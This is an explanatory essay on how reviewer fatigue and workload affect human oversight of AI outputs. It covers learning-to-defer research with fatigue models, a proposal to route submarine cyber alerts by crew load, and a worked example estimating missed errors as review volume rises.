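### Experts who tire

In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first version of learning to defer in which the expert's accuracy depends on how much work she has already done. They mention a published case of a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was typical, though one example can't show that the workload caused the mistake.

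In their model, accuracy rises as the expert warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor. The paper gives three example curves. The table applies the first to a session of 100 cases, a length chosen here for illustration.

| Cases already read | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 20 | 96% |
| 38 | 85% |
| 60 | 73% |
| 100 | 70% |

Suppose the software is 80% sure about a scan. An expert who has read 20 cases is more likely than the software to be right, so she should get the scan, but once she has read 60, the software should handle it. A program that used her average accuracy would make the same choice both times, so one choice would be wrong.

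Each case the software sends to a clinician makes her slightly less accurate on every later one, so the software has to take later cases into account when it decides whether to send her the current one. If her review would raise accuracy on an easy scan by only one percentage point, it may be better to keep that scan from her and save her attention for a difficult one an hour later. Zhang and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error over many simulated sessions, and they set lower and upper limits on the expert's share of the cases. They report higher accuracy than four existing methods when the expert handled the same share.

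However, the test favours their method. The simulated expert always tires, so a program that accounts for fatigue should beat programs that don't. She is also much simpler than a person. Every case tires her equally, whether it is a plain fracture or a puzzling tumour, and she is just as likely to make a mistake on an easy case as on a hard one. Phone calls and other duties don't tire her. She never recovers during a session and starts the next one completely fresh.

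Zhang and colleagues acknowledge some of these simplifications and call the model a first step towards realism. They report that their method worked with simulated experts who were not included in training, including some who tired differently. A hospital might therefore not need to fit a fatigue curve to each doctor, but only if real doctors' fatigue resembles one of the simulated curves.

Mou and colleagues' software infers how reliable the expert is at the moment from her recent record instead of a fixed curve, so it could in principle detect that she had recovered after lunch. They compared this with a simpler version that learns a separate rule for each position in the sequence, such as the tenth case of the day. The simpler version has no rule for the extra cases on a day longer than those in its training data, when a hospital would need one most.

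They tested both versions on ordinary photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, and report that both beat standard learning to defer. The experts were simulated, but for the photographs their accuracy was based on records of real people labelling images. Mou and colleagues found nine labellers who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half of their sessions to the second. This is useful evidence that a simple attention check can miss a serious decline, although the task was sorting everyday pictures rather than clinical work.

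They also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Among 1,000 women without cancer, that would mean about 283 false alarms instead of 173. The difference is large, but late morning is early in the day for exhaustion, so something besides fatigue may have contributed. The result also concerns false alarms, which are a different problem from missed cancers.

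The method depends on knowing whether the expert's recent answers were right. A labeller's answer can be checked against the known label at once. But if a radiologist misses a cancer on a mammogram, nobody may find out until the next screening round, too late to adjust her work that day. Mou and colleagues recognise this difficulty. In their tests, the software received the expert's results only for cases it had passed to her, and they also tried feedback that was late, wrong or missing. A hospital could get quicker feedback by mixing in old scans with known answers, but reading them would use up some of the attention it was trying to protect.

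A more basic obstacle to applying any of this to clinicians who oversee AI is that, in learning to defer, either the software or the expert decides each case. A doctor who approves a drafted note instead starts from the software's answer, which can mislead her, as the made-up ratings misled the radiologists reading mammograms. The relevant figure is the share of wrong drafts she would catch, which may be far lower than her accuracy when working alone.

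In these models, the software decides more cases alone as the expert tires, which is also awkward for anyone who relies on human oversight. This may well be right if the software is by then more accurate than she is. But if its confidence is misplaced, no one will check its mistakes. There would be the least oversight at the end of a long shift, and a hospital would have to show that the unsupervised decisions were safe.

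### Routing alerts on a submarine

Researchers outside medicine have proposed adjusting the reviewer's work without testing her accuracy or attaching sensors to her. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) considers a submarine technician who operates the combat system and, in the paper's scenario, also watches for cyberattacks on nearly a thousand connected devices. Real intrusions appear in the same list as printer updates and faults that nobody can fix at sea, so the technician learns to ignore the display, as a nurse learns to ignore a noisy monitor.

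The usual solution is to send people only the cases the software rates as risky or uncertain. Conklin and colleagues object that this assumes the reviewer has the same capacity at every moment. They propose estimating a submarine crew's load from data already recorded on board. For example, having more than 15 nearby vessels to track or making three or more manoeuvres in the past hour would count as high load, while running deep would count as low.

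The software would then choose among four levels of review for each alert. It could handle the alert itself and log it, ask the technician to check the riskiest step in its reasoning, ask her to check all of its reasoning, or send the alert to specialists on shore. When her workload rose, the software would send her fewer low-value alerts.

The display could withhold alerts when an intrusion would be most damaging, since the same conditions can keep the crew busy. Conklin and colleagues therefore estimate the risk of attack separately from the crew's workload. If the submarine has an open communications link, the software lowers its threshold for showing an alert even when the crew is busy. The software keeps a record of every alert it handles alone for a later audit, and the technician must regularly review a sample of cases that would normally bypass her, so that she doesn't come to approve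 everything.

A hospital could try something similar with data it already has, such as patients per nurse, admissions in the past hour or a resuscitation in progress. It would need to separate load from danger in the same way. When Epic's sepsis alerts surged early in the pandemic, hiding them just because staff were busy could have been disastrous. When load and danger are both high, it is better to send the alert to someone with time to read it, such as the nurse in St. Luke's remote centre.

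No evidence supports any of this yet. Conklin and colleagues call their central claim, that such data predict how well people review, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result", and they have not calibrated the thresholds. The estimate also applies to the whole room, so a technician who slept badly would get the same number of alerts as a well-rested colleague.

### One reviewer's hour

A worked example with invented numbers shows what a model of review capacity needs. A reviewer has an hour for checking, and an AI tool gives her 12 outputs, of which 5% are wrong on average. She spends 4 minutes on each and finishes with 12 minutes to spare. If the tool gives her 18 outputs instead, she has at most 3.3 minutes for each.

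Suppose that her chance of catching an error in t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/2), where e is about 2.718. The first minute gives her a 39% chance of catching it, the second a 39% chance if she has not caught it yet, and so on, so extra time always helps but helps less and less. The number of errors she misses in an hour is then:

missed errors = outputs × share wrong × e^(−t/2)

With 12 outputs, this is 12 × 0.05 × e^(−2), or 0.08. With 18, it is 18 × 0.05 × e^(−1.67), or 0.17. With 50% more outputs, she misses about twice as many errors, because there are more errors to find and she has less time to check each output.

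| Outputs in the hour | Minutes for each | Share of errors caught | Errors missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 86% | 0.08 |
| 15 | 4 | 86% | 0.10 |
| 18 | 3.3 | 81% | 0.17 |
| 24 | 2.5 | 71% | 0.34 |
| 30 | 2 | 63% | 0.55 |

Up to 15 outputs, the errors she misses increase only in proportion to her workload. Beyond that, each additional output also leaves her less time for the others. At 30 outputs, she misses an error about every two hours, compared with one every 12 hours at the start. A manager who looked only at completed reviews would see her productivity rise by 150%.

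We can also use the example to compare ways of coping. If she gave 15 of the 18 outputs their full 4 minutes and signed the other three unread, she would miss 0.25 errors an hour, more than the 0.17 she misses by hurrying through all 18. The hospital could instead buy a better tool, but to keep her misses at 0.08 an hour with 18 outputs, the share of wrong outputs would have to fall from 5% to about 2.4%. It would have to fall further if she became less watchful as errors became rarer.

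We can add fatigue by changing one number. Suppose that late in her shift she needs more time to spot an error, so her chance of catching it becomes 1 − e^(−t/3). With 12 outputs she would miss 0.16 errors an hour, about as many as she missed with 18 when she was fresh. A limit that was safe early in her shift would therefore be too high by the end.

To use such a model, a hospital would have to replace each invented number with a measurement.

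| Quantity | In the example | How a hospital could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs per reviewer per hour, from all tools | 12 to 30 | Combine the logs of every system she uses |
| Time available for checking | 60 minutes | Observe working shifts, since logs miss interruptions and silent reading |
| Share of outputs that are wrong | 5% | Have experts check a random sample from its own patients |
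| Chance of catching an error in a given time | 1 − e^(−t/2) | Plant known errors in simulated work and vary the time allowed |
| Effect of fatigue | t/3 instead of t/2 | Repeat the test at the start and end of shifts |

Software engineers face the same problem with code written by AI, and some of their proposals would help with the first two rows. In *Human Oversight and Overload*, Garousi (2026) suggests recording how long people spend reviewing each AI-written item and how often they discard suggestions. He also suggests setting aside fixed periods for review. His article draws mainly on seven blog posts and similar pieces by practitioners, so it is better as a source of ideas than as evidence that they work.

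The chance of catching an error is the hardest quantity to measure because a study needs so many outputs. With the invented numbers, researchers would need about 740 wrong outputs at each workload to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between catching 86% and 81% of errors, at the usual 5% significance level. If only 5% of outputs were wrong, reviewers would have to read nearly 15,000 at each workload, which would take roughly 1,800 hours in all. The time required may be another reason nobody has done such a study, although that is also an inference.

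A hospital could start by comparing workloads that are further apart, such as 12 and 30 outputs an hour. This would need only about 50 wrong outputs at each workload, which means checking around 1,000 outputs at each, or 100 hours of checking in total. Twenty doctors could do that in five hours each. The result would show whether a proposed workload of 30 an hour is reckless, but not exactly where the doctors' accuracy starts to fall.
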